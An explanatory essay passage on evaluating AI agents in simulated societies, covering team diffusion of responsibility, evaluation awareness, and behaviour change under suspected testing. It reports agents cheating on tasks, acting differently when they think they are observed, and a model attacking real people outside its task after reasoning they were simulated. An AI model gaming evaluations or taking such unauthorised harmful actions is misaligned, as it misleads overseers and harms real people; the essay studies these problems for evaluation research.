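A model that behaves well alone may behave worse among other agents, as the Claude agents did in the mixed town. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent on software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, which also occurs in human groups. Agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on.

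In these tasks, group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably produce a working norm. Naming one agent as safety lead, or having a coordinating agent publish an explicit safety specification, worked better. Agents that share food face different problems from agents that share a software project, so this may not hold in a harvest world.

In another transfer test, a researcher could place a starving neighbour next to one well-fed agent, and later next to five. If the agent that helped when alone now waits for the others, its habit of helping depends on being the only one available to help. An average over the whole society could hide this, since the neighbour might still get fed often enough.

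### Agents that suspect a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before their release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, it warns that several properties that make such systems easy to monitor are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

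The figure is a serious problem for experiments with language-model agents, but it doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of episodes, or even that it always concluded it was in a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness, which is whether a model recognises a test, from evaluation invariance, which is whether it behaves the same either way. A model that always suspected a test but never changed its behaviour would cause no trouble for these experiments.

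Some evidence suggests that a model's suspicion of being tested affects its choices. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts received a score that, on a plain reading, means the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real decision. The figures for three other recent Claude models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema finds the company's wording unclear and complains that it gives little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

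*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 had an opportunity to cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and Fable 5.2 may have cheated less because it read the line as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, rather than because it believed it was being tested. A control line that discourages cheating without mentioning a test would help to separate the two explanations.

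To see how much this could matter, imagine a harvest agent that steals in 34% of encounters when it thinks the situation is real and in 7% when it thinks it is in a test. If it believed that it was in a test 96% of the time, the researchers would observe a theft rate of

$$0.96 \times 7\% + 0.04 \times 34\% \approx 8\%$$

They might reasonably call this agent fairly honest. In real use, if nothing made it suspicious, it would steal about four times as often.

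Bad behaviour is also harder to interpret. Nobody starves in a simulation, so a model that treats it as fiction could take all the berries without wronging anyone, just as people can bankrupt their friends in a board game without being cruel. A researcher who finds that a language model robs the poor in a harvest world therefore has to ask whether it would do the same to someone it treated as real.

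An incident in AISI's testing shows why this excuse needs checking. During a cyber-security evaluation in July 2026, an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

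Good behaviour deserves less trust when a model suspects a test, and the best remedy is to vary the cues that raise this suspicion. Researchers could randomly assign models to versions of the same harvest world with or without such cues, and publish the theft rate for each version. They could also build the moral choice into ordinary work, for example by having agents share a limited computing budget so that one agent's overuse really delays another user's job. The model would then have fewer reasons to suspect a test, and a conclusion that nobody could be harmed would be false.
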